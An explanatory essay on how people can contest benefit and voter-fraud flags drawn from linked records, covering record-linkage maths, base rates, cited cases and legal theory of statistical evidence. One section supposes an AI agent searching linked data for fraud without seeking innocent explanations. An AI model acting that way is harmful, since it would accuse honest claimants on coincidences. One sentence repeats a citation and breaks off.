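# Challenging decisions based on data patterns that people cannot check

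## Findings from linked data and what it means to challenge them

Governments and companies keep records about the same people in many separate databases. They can join these records, a practice called record linkage, to search for combinations of facts that often accompany fraud, error or ineligibility, and flag the people who match for investigation. Often neither the person flagged, nor the official who reviews her case, nor the court that hears her appeal can check the pattern used to flag her. How far she can still challenge the finding depends on why they cannot check the pattern and on what the authority has concluded about her.

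Ms Kerr, an invented claimant, lives with her young son and receives benefit at the single-parent rate. The benefit agency has linked three outside datasets to its own files. The water company's readings for her flat are low for two people, the vehicle register lists her car at another address, and a commercial mailing file shows a second adult receiving post at her flat. No single record would attract attention, but a computer adds them up, finds that the total exceeds a cut-off, and puts her name on a list of people who may have an undeclared partner. She says that she and her son are out all day, that she never updated the car's registration after leaving her mother's house, and that the letters are for her brother, who works abroad.

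The three records do not all support the same conclusion, but a total adds them together anyway. Low water use and the distant car suggest that she lives somewhere else, while the post suggests that somebody lives with her.

Agencies look for cases like hers because a partner's circumstances affect the amount of benefit. The sums involved explain the interest in linking data, whatever one thinks of a particular system. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates that "living together fraud and error", in which claimants who have a partner receive benefit as single people, by intent or by mistake, costs £760 million a year. The UK's National Fraud Initiative (2025), which matches records held by public bodies, began in 1993 as a pilot in which 13 London boroughs compared housing benefit with student awards and found 500 cases of fraud. Its results for England in 2022 to 2024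 include £51.9 million of single-person council tax discount that people had claimed fraudulently or received wrongly. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) puts the total cost of fraud and error to the UK taxpayer at between £55 billion and £81 billion in 2023-24.

### From the data to the appeal

An indicator is a fact in the data, such as the low water reading, that the agency treats as a sign that fraud or ineligibility is more likely. A risk model is the set of rules, or the trained model, that turns indicators into a score and compares it with a cut-off. A flag is the output that marks a person for investigation or action. Procedures differ between countries, but Ms Kerr's case would typically run as follows.

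| Step | What happens | Who can challenge it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage | The agency joins records that it believes concern her or her address | Ms Kerr can dispute a record, if she learns of it; an auditor can test how often the joins go wrong |
| Flag | The risk model scores her above the cut-off | The reviewing official can set the flag aside; an auditor can test how often flags are wrong |
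| Investigation | An official looks into her household | Ms Kerr can answer questions and supply documents; the official can close the case |
| Decision | The agency cuts her benefit and perhaps demands money back | Ms Kerr can ask the agency to reconsider, and then appeal |
| Appeal | A court or tribunal examines the decision | Ms Kerr can attack the agency's evidence; the court can overturn the decision |

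Denmark uses a closely similar system daily. According to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), the benefits authority Udbetaling Danmark has a Joint Data Unit that merges registers of residence, housing, income, tax, health and vehicles, among others. One of its models, "really single", covers people who receive more child allowance or pension because they are single, and looks for claims that are unusual compared with the rest. Its known inputs include income, the size of the home and how long the person has lived in the area. People it flags go on a "wonderlist", and fraud-control teams at the authority or in the municipalities take up their cases. Everyone on the list has already passed an eligibility check, because the model runs only after payments have begun.

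Amnesty campaigns against such systems, and it based this account on interviews and redacted documents about four models out of as many as 60. However, the route from list to caseworker is not in dispute. *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2025*, published by KL, the association of Danish municipalities, counts 20,123 control cases in 2025. A third came from the Joint Data Unit (not necessarily all from its models), 48 per cent from the municipalities' own departments and 10 per cent from anonymous tips.

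### Why nobody can check the pattern

The most obvious reason people cannot check these patterns is secrecy. In the documents it gave to Amnesty, Udbetaling Danmark blacked out many of the inputs and the weight of each one. It refused to release code or data and turned down a joint audit, partly because it said fraudsters could learn how to get past the controls. Municipal caseworkers receive the predictions without the workings, so they may know no more about the pattern than the claimant does. The concern about fraudsters is partly valid, since a few people would leave the tap running to avoid being flagged if Ms Kerr's agency published its water threshold. But secrecy is a choice that somebody with enough authority can reverse. A court did not accept it in the case of SyRI, a Dutch system for profiling welfare fraud. An ombudsman can also apply pressure. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Myndigheder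 kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025), an opinion by the Danish parliament's ombudsman, contains a request that Udbetaling Danmark reopen a case involving its description of six control tools that use AI.

Even if the agency disclosed everything, Ms Kerr could do little with it without experts and software. She could check a score by hand if it used three indicators with a published weight for each. But "Really single" is an isolation forest, a technique that combines many randomly built decision trees to find records that stand apart from the others, and neither a claimant nor a judge could tell from a printout of the trees why the claimant's record stood apart. The size of the file is also an obstacle, because whether a household is unusual depends on all the other households in the file, and no one can go through those by hand.

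Even an open and simple model can be impossible to check if no one knows the true answers to compare its output with. To test the pattern in Ms Kerr's case, an auditor would want to know how many people with low water use, a car elsewhere and a second adult's post really do have an undeclared partner. That requires a set of households whose situation someone has established by other means. Udbetaling Danmark's model for bogus employment in maternity claims was at least trained on known frauds, though only about 30 of them. "Really single" was trained on none. It finds unusual cases, and the link between being unusual and being ineligible is assumed. The authority also told Amnesty that it continually overwrites its record of which cases the models classed as high-risk, so outsiders have little to compare later findings with. AI safety researchers study the general problem of how people can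 judge AI outputs that they cannot check unaided, which they call scalable oversight.

### Conclusions with and without a fact behind them

An uncheckable pattern matters much less when somebody can check the conclusion drawn from it. An official who knows nothing about the model can find out whether a partner lives with Ms Kerr by visiting the flat, speaking to neighbours or asking the brother for his lease abroad. If no partner lives with her, the ground for cutting her benefit is gone, regardless of whether the model was secret, enormous or never validated.

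Even a question like whether two people live together can be hard to settle, because "living together" is partly a legal category. Amnesty International warns that the Danish model may flag married people who live apart because of a disability, older couples who keep separate homes, and households of several generations. In some of those cases, everyone may agree on the facts but disagree about what the rules count as a couple. It is also hard to prove that nobody stays the night. Still, both sides can bring evidence of a kind that courts are used to weighing.

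Matters stand differently if the agency concludes only that Ms Kerr is "high risk". That conclusion rests on the pattern alone. An official who visits and finds no trace of a partner has not refuted it, since plenty of people with a high score will turn out to have no partner. Nor can she offer a better number in its place. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a paper on what risk scores mean, *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), 

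gives the reason: even if each person has some true probability, observed outcomes cannot reveal it, and cannot even show whether those probabilities are all zeros and ones or something in between. The author of *On Individual Risk* (2014) went through several accounts of what one person's risk might be and found all of them wanting to some degree. He would judge a forecaster by how the forecasts turn out over time. That is a sensible test of a model, but one woman with one household cannot run it.

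Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, formally distinguish two kinds of correct decision. Let y be 1 if a partner lives with Ms Kerr and 0 if not. The "normatively correct" decision equals y. The agency cannot see y, so it works from features x (water, car, post) and picks a threshold τ, the probability above which it will act. The "epistemically correct" decision is 1 if P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that a person with those features lives with a partner, is greater than τ, and 0 otherwise. The agency's actual decision uses an estimate of that probability and the feature values it has on file, either of which may be wrong.

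Suppose that 40 per cent of households with exactly Ms Kerr's readings contain an undeclared partner, and that τ is 0.3. A decision against her is then epistemically correct, but if she belongs to the other 60 per cent, it is also normatively incorrect. If the agency has to establish that a partner lives there, she can argue about y and win. If it has to establish only that she is high risk, y is no longer relevant, and she must show that the file is wrong, that the estimate is off or that the threshold is too low. She may be able to correct the file, but the estimate depends on data about thousands of other households, and the threshold is a matter of policy.

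The same divide appears in European data protection law. Häuselmann and Custers, in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (2024), read the case law as requiring a person who wants a correction to bring objectively verifiable evidence that the replacement is accurate. That is easy for a date of birth but impossible for a prediction about future conduct. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), conclude from rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that people have some control over the data that go into an assessment but very little over how others evaluate them. Häuselmann and Custers think the right to correction extends to inferences, and Wachter and Mittelstadt disagree. On either view, Ms Kerr can correct the address of her car but would struggle to prove what her score ought to be.

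Agencies can move from one kind of conclusion to the other. Udbetaling Danmark says that it takes no action until a caseworker has reviewed the individual case, so a flag is a reason to investigate, and the decision rests on facts. The person affected can then challenge the whole basis of the decision. A challenge is more limited if the investigation is inconclusive and the official relies on the flag to decide. It is also limited when the flag itself leads to harm, such as a home visit or months of questions, because there is no finding of fact for a court to overturn.

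### Contestability, recourse and justification

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". A person who has this ability can show that a past decision about them was wrong and have it reversed. "Revoked" also covers review, correction and a fresh run of the procedure. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the first. The gap between the two can be wide, and the brother's lease might well get Ms Kerr's case reopened without settling it. They also assume, for simplicity, that a machine takes the decision alone. In Ms Kerr's case an official stands between the score and the decision, and may misuse a sound score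 or make up for a bad one, so she has the official's reasoning to contest too.

A person can understand a decision and still be unable to challenge it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) separates the question "why this decision?" from the question "was it correct?" and lists five points at which a challenge can fail. Ms Kerr may get no reasons, or no evidence with which to test the reasons she gets. If she has evidence, she may have nowhere to take it. The appeal body may have no clear standard for deciding in her favour. Even if she wins, the agency may never correct her record.

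Recourse is the ability to get a different decision in future by changing one's circumstances. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have brought an interview. The applicant accepts the decision as sound and wants to know how to do better, whereas a person who contests a decision believes it is wrong and may face an institution with an interest in hiding the error. Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as changing both the decision and the underlying truth, as when a borrower pays off old debts and becomes a better risk. Ms Kerr could bring her score below the cut-off by re-registering the car, redirecting her brother's letters and running longer baths, but this would not change who lives with her. If she is telling the truth about that, the facts already support her.

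Justification, in Huang and Grote's sense, concerns whether using the model is defensible at all, across everyone it affects, and includes reliability, fairness and legitimacy. The developers and the authority have to show that it is, which takes expertise that few claimants have, whereas a claimant who contests a single decision has to find the error. Whether the model is justified and whether a particular decision is correct are separate questions, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time is still wrong about some people, and one that treats a group unjustly may have judged a particular member of it correctly.

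*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) uses "contesting" more broadly, to include challenges by public-interest groups, employee collectives and regulators to a system's design or an institution's practice, as well as to single decisions. In Huang and Grote's terms, many of these are disputes about justification. The paper's cases include the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor and parents received wrongful repayment demands between 2013 and 2019. A parent could contest the repayment demand, but the use of nationality was a fault in the whole system that one family's file would hardly have revealed.

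## How records are linked and scored

Before the benefit agency can compare Ms Kerr's claim with outside records, it has to work out which ones are about her. The simplest method is an exact match on an identifier. If the benefit file and the tax file both hold her National Insurance number, a computer joins the two records, and the result is nearly always right. But the water company and the mailing firm have no reason to hold that number, so the agency has to match their records using names, addresses and dates of birth, which people misspell, change and share.

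One way to link untidy data is to use a list of rules. In 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) linked the 2021 census to NHS patient records using 37 rules, applied from strictest to loosest. The strictest required the same names, sex, date of birth and postcode. Looser rules allowed a nickname, a surname that differed by one letter, a swapped day and month of birth, or a postcode from a year earlier. A pair of records either meets a rule or doesn't, so the rule doesn't measure how strong the match is.

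### Weighing the evidence for a match

Probabilistic linkage supplies that measure. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the theory in 1969, building on work by Newcombe and colleagues from 1959, and *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) describes their method as still widely used. It compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field:

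- m is the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to the same person.
- u is the probability that the field agrees if they belong to different people.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's linkage software Splink, describes m, the probability that a field agrees when two records belong to the same person, as a measure of data quality. It describes u, the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, as a measure of coincidence. Typing errors and house moves bring m below 1. Sex has a u of about 0.5, because two strangers are the same sex about half the time, while date of birth might have a u of 0.0001.

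If a field agrees, it adds a weight of log2(m/u). If it disagrees, it adds log2((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person. The total also includes a starting weight, log2(λ/(1−λ)), where λ is the probability that two records picked at random match. A total of M corresponds to a match probability of 2^M/(1+2^M).

Suppose the agency compares Ms Kerr's benefit record with an entry in the vehicle register that has her name and date of birth but a different postcode. The values of m and u below are illustrative.

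| Field | Result | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forename | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 |
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.57 |
| Date of birth | Agrees | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.26 |
| Postcode | Disagrees | 0.80 | 0.00001 | −2.32 |

The four weights add up to 25.08. If the register holds 30 million people and she is one of them, a random entry has a one in 30 million chance of being hers, which gives a starting weight of −24.84. Adding the two gives 0.24, which corresponds to a probability of about 54 per cent that the entry is hers. If the postcode had agreed, the probability would have been over 99.99 per cent.

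The probability that the record is Ms Kerr's is only 54 per cent, even though the full name and date of birth match. In a file of 30 million, there is about a one in seven chance that a stranger shares those details, and her own entry would show a different postcode only one time in five. The different postcode also makes the car a doubtful indicator. The agency treats a car at another address as a sign that Ms Kerr lives elsewhere, but it is also evidence that the car belongs to another woman with the same name. The car is hers, as she has said, but the agency did not know that when it scored her.

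The size of the file strongly affects the probability of a match. In Splink's worked example, that probability is about 0.999 even though the date of birth and the city both disagree. This is because the email address agrees, which is strong evidence, and the starting weight is only −6.67, or odds of roughly one in a hundred.

Fellegi and Sunter then set two cut-offs. A pair above the upper one is a match, a pair below the lower one is a non-match, and a pair in between stays undecided, usually until a clerk looks at it. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains that the cut-offs follow from the error rates the user will tolerate, and that the best procedure meets those rates with the fewest undecided pairs. In its 2023 work, ONS used a single cut-off for records that the rules had not linked. It accepted pairs with a weight of at least 14.50 and a probability of at least 0.90 and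 rejected the rest, so a pair at 54 per cent would have stayed unlinked. An agency looking for fraud might choose a lower cut-off, because every missed link could be a missed case. Ms Kerr could not tell from the flag which cut-off the agency had chosen.

The weights also depend on assumptions. *Death registrations to Census linkage project* (2013), from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), explains that calculating m and u exactly would require knowing which records truly match, so the bureau estimates them. Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent. Forenames go in and out of fashion, so two women born on the same day are more likely to share a forename than two random people, and the sum then overstates the evidence that their records match.

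### How often links are wrong

The best recent figures for benefit records come from ONS, which linked the 2021 census of England and Wales to DWP and tax data and had people check samples of the links. ONS estimated that 99.87 per cent of the links were correct. The reviewers found no errors in the 975 exact matches they checked. Links made by near-exact rules were correct 99.31 per cent of the time, compared with 89.85 per cent for probabilistic links. Fewer than 1 per cent of links were probabilistic, and these were the hard cases that the easier methods had failed to match.

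The same exercise for the 2011 census went less well. ONS estimated that 97.76 per cent of the links were correct, which leaves about 1.2 million wrong ones. The population index used for matching held records only from 2016 onwards, so names and addresses could have changed in the five years after the census. Neither estimate covers mistakes in the index. Plachta and Collyer (2023), in *Linking of the 2021 Census to massive linked administrative data*, found that the index wrongly split 2.3 per cent of the people in their subsample across several entries and merged 0.3 per cent with somebody else. Merging is the more dangerous error for a claimant because it puts another person's details in her file.

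The statisticians who produced these results had good data and no stake in the outcome. Linkage can be less accurate with other data. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Fellegi-Sunter method on 62,000 pairs of Indiana records that people had also judged by hand. The method found between 70 and 97 per cent of the true matches, depending on the age group and dataset. Its accuracy varied most where fields were missing or contradictory. The human reviewers disagreed with each other on 3.9 per cent of pairs, so the judgments used to measure the method's accuracy were also imperfect.

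Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, reviewed 51 freedom of information requests about the DWP's fraud detection and found that the department would not release accuracy or error rates for its analytical tools. Outsiders therefore cannot compare its fraud work with other systems.

The chance that a person has at least one wrong link grows as an agency adds datasets. If each of k links is right with probability p and the errors are independent, that chance is 1 − p^k. When each link is right 98 per cent of the time, it is 9.6 per cent for five links and 18 per cent for ten. If links were right 99.87 per cent of the time, as in the 2021 exercise, five links would produce at least one error for 0.65 per cent of people. At 89.85 per cent, the figure for that exercise's probabilistic matches, five links would do so for 41 per cent.

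The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a name that is garbled in one database will often cause errors in the next. With five links that are each 98 per cent accurate, the share of people with at least one error can range from 2 per cent, if the same people have every error, to 10 per cent, if no one has more than one. When errors cluster, fewer people have them, but each of those people has more. Li and Milne (2024), in *Addressing Linkage Errors in the New Zealand Integrated Data Infrastructure*, found that the biases from wrong and missed links in a simple statistical model were often within acceptable limits, though they also warn that the effect accumulates as researchers add sources. Researchers can tolerate some wrong links because errors can cancel out when they estimate an average, but an agency that acts on one person's file cannot rely on this.

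Young adults, people born abroad and ethnic minorities are the hardest to link. People in their twenties made up 33 per cent of the 2021 census records that failed to link to the index, but 13 per cent of those that linked through to a National Insurance number. People born outside the UK made up 27 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second. In the NHS linkage, ONS matched 90 per cent as many people in their twenties as the overall rate would predict, and 89 per cent as many Chinese people. ONS suggests that young men and recent migrants have less contact with public services, and that its methods work better for Western names, even after it added a nickname list and allowed for names in a different order. *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* (2024), which linked the records of a mental health provider in England to the 2011 census, had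 its lowest match rates among young adults, ethnic minorities and people in deprived areas.

Most of this evidence concerns missed links. A missed link can harm a claimant when the missing record would have cleared her. If the agency fails to link the record of Ms Kerr's brother moving abroad, its data show only that a man gets post at her flat. There is less evidence about who is affected by wrong links, but it suggests a similar pattern. In the 2011 exercise, 4.8 per cent of links were wrong for census entries that led to more than one National Insurance number, against 1.6 per cent for entries without such a conflict. People from ethnic minorities and people born abroad were overrepresented among the entries with a conflict.

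### When a correct record proves something else

Even if every record is accurate and every link is right, the agency can take a record as proof of something it does not show.

In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security's SAVE system checks names on states' voter rolls against Social Security and other federal data and flags possible noncitizens. The Washington Times (2026) reports that it had helped to flag more than 25,000 by March 2026. Social Security's citizenship data can be outdated or incomplete. A woman who got her number as a foreign student and became a citizen ten years later may still be listed as a noncitizen because, as PolitiFact explains, the Social Security Administration has historically relied on people to come in and report the change. SAVE treats the old entry, which was correct when it was made, as evidence of her current status. According to CBPP, a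 US policy institute, about a quarter of Social Security records contain no citizenship entry at all, since the database was designed to administer benefits rather than to record citizenship.

In Texas the system flagged 2,724 voters, according to Contreras (2026), a reporter for the news site Votebeat. Her article *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (2026) reports that some of them had already proved their citizenship to the state's Department of Public Safety, and that the secretary of state told counties to reinstate any they had removed. By September officials had confirmed that nearly 600 flagged voters were citizens and had referred 117 people for investigation, according to her article *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (2026). *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) describes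 an examination of SAVE which found that 22 per cent of the people flagged were citizens. Out-of-date entries may not explain all the false flags, because wrong links can cause them too. The Homeland Security agency that runs SAVE says it checks by hand for inconsistencies when the tool flags people who say they are citizens.

Benefit agencies make the same kind of error. Michigan's MiDAS system accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud over two years with no human involvement, and an audit found 93 per cent of the accusations wrong. One fault listed in *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) is that MiDAS did not separate fraud from innocent mistakes. A discrepancy between two records does not show that anybody lied. British officials made a similar mistake when they took a missing record of a return journey as a sign that a parent had emigrated.

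All three of Ms Kerr's indicators are open to this objection. The meter measures water use, not the number of people in the home. The vehicle register gives the address that a keeper last reported, which may not be where the car is. The mailing file shows where firms send a man's letters. The DWP uses similar sources. Currie and Spring found that it has an agreement with the vehicle licensing agency for data on who lives in a household, and a contract with a credit reference agency to help find undeclared partners. Correcting a record does not fix a wrong inference drawn from it, because the record may already be accurate. Ms Kerr has to challenge the inference itself, so she needs to know which inference the agency drew.

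### From indicators to a score

The simplest risk model gives each indicator a fixed number of points. Ms Kerr's agency gives 3 for low water use, 4 for a car at another address and 5 for a second adult's post. She has all three, so her total is 12, above the cut-off of 10.

If she knew the points for each indicator, she could see that removing any one of them would take her below the cut-off. Her total would be 9 without the water reading, 8 without the car and 7 without the post. If she does not know the points, she cannot tell which objection is worth making. Agencies often withhold the points, as the Dutch government did with SyRI.

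The total also does not show how sure the agency was of each fact. If the agency had accepted the vehicle record at 54 per cent, the car would still have added its full 4 points, as if she had brought in the registration document herself.

Adding points has the same weakness as adding match weights. It is sound only if the indicators are independent once one knows whether there is a partner. Two of Ms Kerr's indicators may share an innocent cause, which the model would then count twice. A woman who spends most of her time at work and at her mother's house will use little water at home, and may well leave the car registered at her mother's address.

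Officials can choose the points by judgement, or a computer can derive them from past cases. In the second approach, developers give the computer a file of old claims with the indicators for each and a label for the outcome, and it searches for the weights that best reproduce the labels. Logistic regression, a common method, still produces something like a points table:

log(p/(1−p)) = b0 + b1 × water + b2 × car + b3 × post

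Here p is the estimated probability of an undeclared partner, each indicator is 1 if present and 0 if not, and the computer finds the values of b. Models built from decision trees don't give each indicator a fixed number of points. A tree can first split households by whether a second adult gets post there and then treat low water use differently in each branch. That could help Ms Kerr, because such a model can take into account that low water use and a second adult's post support opposite conclusions, which a simple total ignores. But she would no longer have a fixed table showing how many points each indicator added to her score.

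In its data matching, the DWP compares a claim with other bodies' records and refers discrepancies to staff. The department also trained a model on past advance claims. This Advances Model, live since May 2022, scores people who ask for an advance on their first Universal Credit payment. A caseworker then either pays a high-scoring claim or asks for more information. Currie and Spring also list a "Living Together Model", which was still a pilot when the department answered requests about it.

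### What past investigations teach a model

A trained model depends on the quality of its labels, and a label of "fraud" usually exists because an official once investigated the case. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 10,000 claimants each, and in both 5 per cent have an undeclared partner. Officials have investigated 2,000 people in the first and 500 in the second, picked at random within each, and found every undeclared partner among them. Their files now contain 100 cases from the first neighbourhood and 25 from the second. If the developers label everyone else as honest, the model will treat people in the first neighbourhood as four times as risky, only because officials investigated four times as many people there. If the agency then sends its investigators where the scores are high, the next set of labels will seem to confirm the pattern.

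Training only on investigated cases would solve the problem in this example, since the rate among them is 5 per cent in both neighbourhoods. But if officials had investigated people regardless of suspicion in the first neighbourhood and only strong suspects in the second, the second would look worse than it is. To correct for this, developers need to know how officials chose their cases, and old files seldom record that.

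A better remedy is to check some people at random. The DWP does a version of this with the Advances Model. It sends caseworkers a random sample of claims that did not score as high-risk, without telling them which claims these are. The caseworkers' findings do not depend on anyone's earlier suspicion, so they can reveal fraud that the model misses and groups whose risk it overestimates. However, the sample must be large enough to support conclusions about small groups.

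The department's February 2024 analysis of the Advances Model found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Gilman attributes bias in such systems largely to training data that reflect past discrimination. This may be part of the explanation, but differences between groups can have other causes. A pre-launch analysis had found some bias towards older claimants, which the National Audit Office said was to be expected because fraudsters are more likely to say they are over 25 to claim a higher payment. Telling the two explanations apart requires outcomes from cases that nobody had selected as suspicious.

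### When an AI agent searches the data

A fixed model applies the same test to everybody. A language model that works as an agent, writing its own database queries, could read Ms Kerr's file, pick out what looks odd and search for more. Few examples from public bodies have been documented. At the DWP, Currie and Spring found data matching and trained classifiers up to mid-2025, and the department said that its Targeted Case Reviews, which check claims already in payment, use automation but no machine learning. Gilman writes that DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, alleged widespread fraud in federal programmes, fired workers and replaced them with AI to detect it. Neither source describes an agent choosing its own searches through linked records, so any account of the consequences still rests mostly on reasoning.

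The biggest change would be that coincidences become weaker evidence. Suppose the linked data contain 200 facts about each household, and each fact looks suspicious in 1 out of 50 honest households, independently of the rest. If the agency names three of these facts in advance, only about 8 honest households in a million will show all three. But honest households have four suspicious facts on average, and about 76 per cent have at least three. An agent that is free to search all the data can therefore find three true but suspicious facts about most honest households.

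An auditor would also have less to test. She can run a fixed model on thousands of households and count its mistakes, but a pattern that an agent assembled for one woman has no track record. The auditor could still measure how often the agent's accusations are right overall. Unless the agency required it to use ordinary linkage software, the agent might also join records by interpreting the names and addresses itself, which would leave no match weight or cut-off on file.

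An agent could also make fewer errors of meaning than a points table. It can read a caseworker's notes, take into account that a tenant who is out all day uses little water, and look for the brother's foreign address before it reports a second adult. Whether it does this depends on its instructions, and an agent told only to find fraud probably won't look for innocent explanations. The agency would need to keep a log of every search, including those that found nothing suspicious. Without the log, Ms Kerr could answer each fact the agent cited, but she could not show how many places it had searched before it found them.

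## What a flag proves about one person

Even if every record in Ms Kerr's file is hers, it still matters what share of the people the model flags are ineligible. That share is called the model's precision, and it can be low even when the model is good.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all claimants who are ineligible. The other two describe the model: t is the share of ineligible claimants it catches, and c is the share of eligible claimants it clears. Correct flags make up b × t of all claimants and wrong flags make up (1 − b) × (1 − c), so:

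precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)(1 − c))

If 2 per cent of 1,000,000 claimants are ineligible, there are 20,000 ineligible claimants. A model that catches 80 per cent of them flags 16,000 people correctly. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980,000 eligible claimants, it flags another 49,000 people. Only about 25 per cent of the 65,000 people flagged would be ineligible.

The model wrongly flags only one in 20 eligible claimants, but there are 49 eligible claimants for every ineligible one, so most of the people it flags are eligible. Its 95 per cent accuracy therefore does not mean that a flagged person is 95 per cent likely to be ineligible.

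A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a claimant is ineligible from 2 per cent to 25 per cent. For people the model clears, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent. A flag multiplies the odds of ineligibility by t/(1 − c), which is 16 here, so they rise from 1:49 to 16:49. The starting odds depend on the population, so the model's precision does too. It would be 14 per cent at a base rate of 1 per cent, 46 per cent at 5 per cent and 64 per cent at 10 per cent. An agency that pilots a model on a group with a lot of fraud will therefore see higher precision than when it later uses the model on everyone.

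The agency can also increase precision by raising the cut-off, but then it misses more ineligible people. The figures below are illustrative and use the same 1,000,000 claimants.

| Cut-off | Ineligible caught | Eligible cleared | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 85% | 18,000 | 147,000 | 11% |
| Medium | 80% | 95% | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| High | 50% | 99% | 10,000 | 9,800 | 51% |
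| Very high | 20% | 99.9% | 4,000 | 980 | 80% |

Precision is an average over everyone on the list, so none of these percentages is Ms Kerr's own probability. Her score was 12 against a cut-off of 10, and people just over a cut-off are usually less likely to be ineligible than people far above it. The average also hides differences between groups. Suppose a quarter of claimants belong to a group with a base rate of 5 per cent and the rest to a group with a base rate of 1 per cent. The overall rate is still 2 per cent, but a flag at the medium cut-off would mean a 46 per cent chance of being ineligible for someone in the first group and 14 per cent for someone in the second. Ms Kerr is a single parent, a tenant and a resident of a particular street, and each of these groups may have a different base rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem.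 Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, notes that a base rate can change with how one defines the population.

### When the odds favour the agency

At the high cut-off in the table, slightly more than half of the flags are correct. Civil courts in Britain and the United States ask whether a claim is more likely true than false. If that means only a probability above 50 per cent, the agency could win against all 19,800 flagged people without investigating any household, and 9,800 of them would lose money they were entitled to. The view that standards of proof are thresholds of probability is a form of legal probabilism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes puzzles about "naked" statistical evidence as a key challenge to it.

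An American court faced a similar question in Smith v Rapid Transit (1945). A bus had forced a driver into a parked car. She did not see the bus clearly, but Rapid Transit ran the only bus line on the street where this happened, so she sued the company. The court ruled against her. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith quotes the judge's explanation that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her but that "this was not enough".

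Philosophers have since simplified the example. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which the Blue Bus Company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area and there is no other evidence. Courts typically would not hold the company liable. Yet they would accept a witness who says she recognised a Blue Bus bus, even if she is right only 70 per cent of the time.

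L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case, introduced in 1977, is closer to a list of flags. In a common version, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 300 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and they sue John because he was there. The probability that he gatecrashed is 70 per cent. But Blome-Tillmann points out in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* that if the organisers can win against John, they can win against everyone in the stadium, including the 300 who paid.

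### What a bare statistic might lack

One answer is that the evidence has no causal connection with what the defendant did. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines an accident in a town where six out of ten cabs are red. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also count, because it would explain why a red cab caused the accident. The company's share of the town's cabs has neither kind of connection to the accident. A jury that relies on it is right only by luck, and Thomson has considerable sympathy with the view that this makes the verdict unjust.

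Blome-Tillmann's best counterexample is Hannah, who climbs the fence first and inspires hundreds of others to follow. Her gatecrashing causes the statistic that the organisers use against her, but it still seems wrong to find her liable just because most of the crowd didn't pay. Thomson could reply that she asked for an "appropriate" causal connection and that this one isn't appropriate. That reply is reasonable, but Thomson would then have to say what makes a connection appropriate.

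Enoch and colleagues ask instead whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. (Statisticians use the same word for t, the share of true cases caught.) If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70 per cent of the buses, so a finding based on market share is insensitive.

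They think courts should care about sensitivity because it preserves the incentive to obey the law, not for its own sake. If 98 per cent of a crowd has gatecrashed and courts convict on that figure, John will lose whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has little reason to buy one. The same argument applies to benefits. If an agency cuts payments to everyone who fits a profile, a claimant who fits it gains little by being honest. Chiao replies that the effect depends on how much people know about the evidence courts use, and that people also obey the law for moral and social reasons.

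Smith makes a more serious objection, that a court often cannot tell whether evidence is sensitive without first deciding the case. In Ms Kerr's file, if the man who gets post at her flat is her partner, there would be no post without him, so the evidence is sensitive. If he is her brother, the post would arrive anyway, so it is not. An official therefore has to decide who the man is before deciding whether the post is sensitive evidence. Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity marks the difference in enough central cases, and Enoch and Spectre (2019) maintain in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* that their account can deal with the counterexamples.

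Smith proposes a test that a court can apply to the evidence in front of it. Evidence gives a claim "normic support" if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If a witness says that the bus was a Blue Bus bus and it wasn't, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If the only evidence is that Blue Bus runs 70 per cent of the buses, and the bus belonged to another company, there is nothing to explain. Smith would require normic support in addition to a high probability.

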